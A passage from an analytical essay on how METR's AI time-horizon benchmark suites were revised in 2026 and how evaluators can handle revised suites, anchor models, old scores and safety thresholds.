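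METR's figures for how long tasks take people are uncertain. By METR's estimate, 80% of single human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates come within a factor of four. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28% to 47%. METR leaves those attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so the higher figures aren't necessarily better.

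Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves because a constant proportional error cancels. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the trend keeps its slope. But an error that grows with task length changes the slope. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have given its harder tasks to its better testers, which would make those tasks look too short, though the available data can't test this. If true lengths were proportional to measured lengths raised to the power 1.1, a measured doubling time of 131 days would actually be 119. This matters for revised suites because revisions usually add hard tasks, whose human times are the least certain.

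### The November 2026 suite

METR's second revision of the year addressed the shortage of hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models on work relevant to AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks it expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

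Readers comparing the pace of progress on the two suites need to use the same period for both, because the January suite gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The comparison also depends on how METR joined the new tasks to the old. Running the same models on all the tasks would put the results on one scale. Attaching new estimates to a series of old ones, as METR did in January for the three earliest models, would mix real progress with the effect of the new tasks.

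The November update also includes work that METR can't score automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers judge the designs. The researchers found none useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These ratings show improvement, but there is no obvious way to convert them into a time horizon in minutes. OpenAI similarly reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. An old time horizon is still evidence about programming tasks with clear answers, but it was never strong evidence about work that depends on judgement.

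### Versions, frozen suites and re-runs

METR numbers its suites and keeps the old chart available beside the new one, so readers can tell which version produced a given figure. Inspect Evals also numbers its versions. When a new version comes out, it gives evaluators two options: re-run the old models on the new version, or freeze the old version and run new models on that.

Freezing a suite takes less work than re-running models on a revised one, and it lets a series of scores continue. But it also keeps every known fault, and eventually the leading models will pass nearly everything. To evaluate a model, METR runs each task six times, for about a thousand runs in all, and checks suspicious successes by hand, which takes at least one to two weeks. Re-running may also be impossible for older models, since providers retire them. METR ran one version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks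 before providers retired them, but only in the old harness.

In their paper on agent evaluation, Zhu and colleagues set a stricter rule. They allow a comparison across versions only if both results concern the same target under compatible conditions, and they want some anchor systems run on both versions. METR's comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the new suite largely meets this standard, but its trend line from GPT-2 to 2026 does not, because the first three points come from other tasks and another harness.

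Keller and colleagues, writing for NIST, distinguished benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which helps in choosing between the two options. Benchmark accuracy is the score on one fixed set of items, and a frozen suite preserves it. Generalized accuracy is the score on all items of that kind. An evaluator who cares about generalized accuracy can change the items without starting a new series, but only if the new ones come from the same population. METR's experience suggests that this is hard to guarantee without a written rule for choosing tasks.

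### What to do when the suite changes

An evaluator with a revised suite should begin by listing what changed: the items, the grading, the harness, the way she chose the tests, or the system. This often reduces the work, because some changes need no new runs. In 13 of METR's tasks, only the human time changed. The models' old passes and failures on those tasks remain valid, and METR could refit the curve with the new times. Correcting a wrong answer key may not need new runs either, if she has the transcripts. A change to the harness affects every item and needs new runs.

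She then runs anchor systems on both versions. The anchors should cover the range of ability she cares about, because an anchor in the middle can miss a stretch in the scale, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have done. If the harness changed along with the items, she should run at least two or three anchors on all four combinations of old and new items and harnesses. She should run models near retirement first. Where the two versions share items, she should compare results item by item, since confidence intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference.

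With the anchors' results, she can decide what to do with each old score. She should correct any known faults first, then discount the score for the doubt that remains. If she can no longer run a model, she may be able to estimate its new score from the anchors. METR's table of re-estimated models has no new figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose old horizon was 122 minutes. The line fitted to the seven anchors predicts 148 minutes on the new suite, with a 95% range of about 71 to 306. The range is wide because the anchors scatter considerably around the line, and it leaves out some of the uncertainty in the old figure.

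Where she has no bridge between versions, she should keep the old result under its old version number and not convert it. GPT-2, for example, is far below the weakest of the seven anchors, so the line gives no reliable estimate for it. If she has to include such a model in a trend, she can show how the trend changes if the model's horizon is, say, half or twice the old figure. A single trend line joining old and new results, with the usual error bars, would look much more certain than it is.

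Any safety threshold set on the old scale needs separate attention. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for every model with a horizon of at least two hours (120 minutes). o3's horizon was 94 minutes on the old suite. On the new one, it is 121 minutes in METR's main estimate and 119 in the crossed runs. Whether o3 crossed the threshold would then depend on the revision and on chance variation in the runs, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

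The company could convert the threshold. The four anchors nearest to two hours on the old scale (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5) rose by 26% on average, so two hours on the old suite corresponds to about two and a half on the new one. Individual anchors would put it anywhere from 129 to 186 minutes. Conversion makes sense if the company chose two hours because models with that score on the old suite seemed close to being dangerous. If it chose two hours because it worked out that some dangerous project takes an expert that long, the threshold should stay the same. In that case, if the new suite measures horizons better, o3 was always closer to the threshold than the company believed. A company that never wrote down its reason will find either choice hard to defend. Until it has decided, the cautious course is to apply the safeguards to any model that crosses the threshold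 on either suite.

Re-running old models takes time away from testing new ones, which are usually more dangerous. METR re-estimated fewer than half of its models and still learned how the revision had changed the scale, so re-running a few well-chosen old models may be enough. An evaluator who has a good new suite and cares only whether today's system is acceptable may not need to re-run any, unless her threshold comes from the old suite.

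There is also a case for accepting a clean break. METR thought its January suite was enough of an improvement to justify slightly changing what it measured, and that seems reasonable. Evaluators who insist on continuity can end up keeping a bad test because it has a long history. A break is clearly right when the new tests measure something else, as METR's judgement tasks do, or when the best anchors all score so near the top of the old suite that they can't show how the scales correspond.

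A break between versions of a suite is more worrying when a developer decides on it alone, shortly before one of its models would have crossed a threshold. Outsiders then can't tell whether the developer changed the suite to improve it or to avoid the threshold. Running both versions on the next model released and publishing both results would require one extra evaluation and make it much harder to hide a rise in risk by changing the test.
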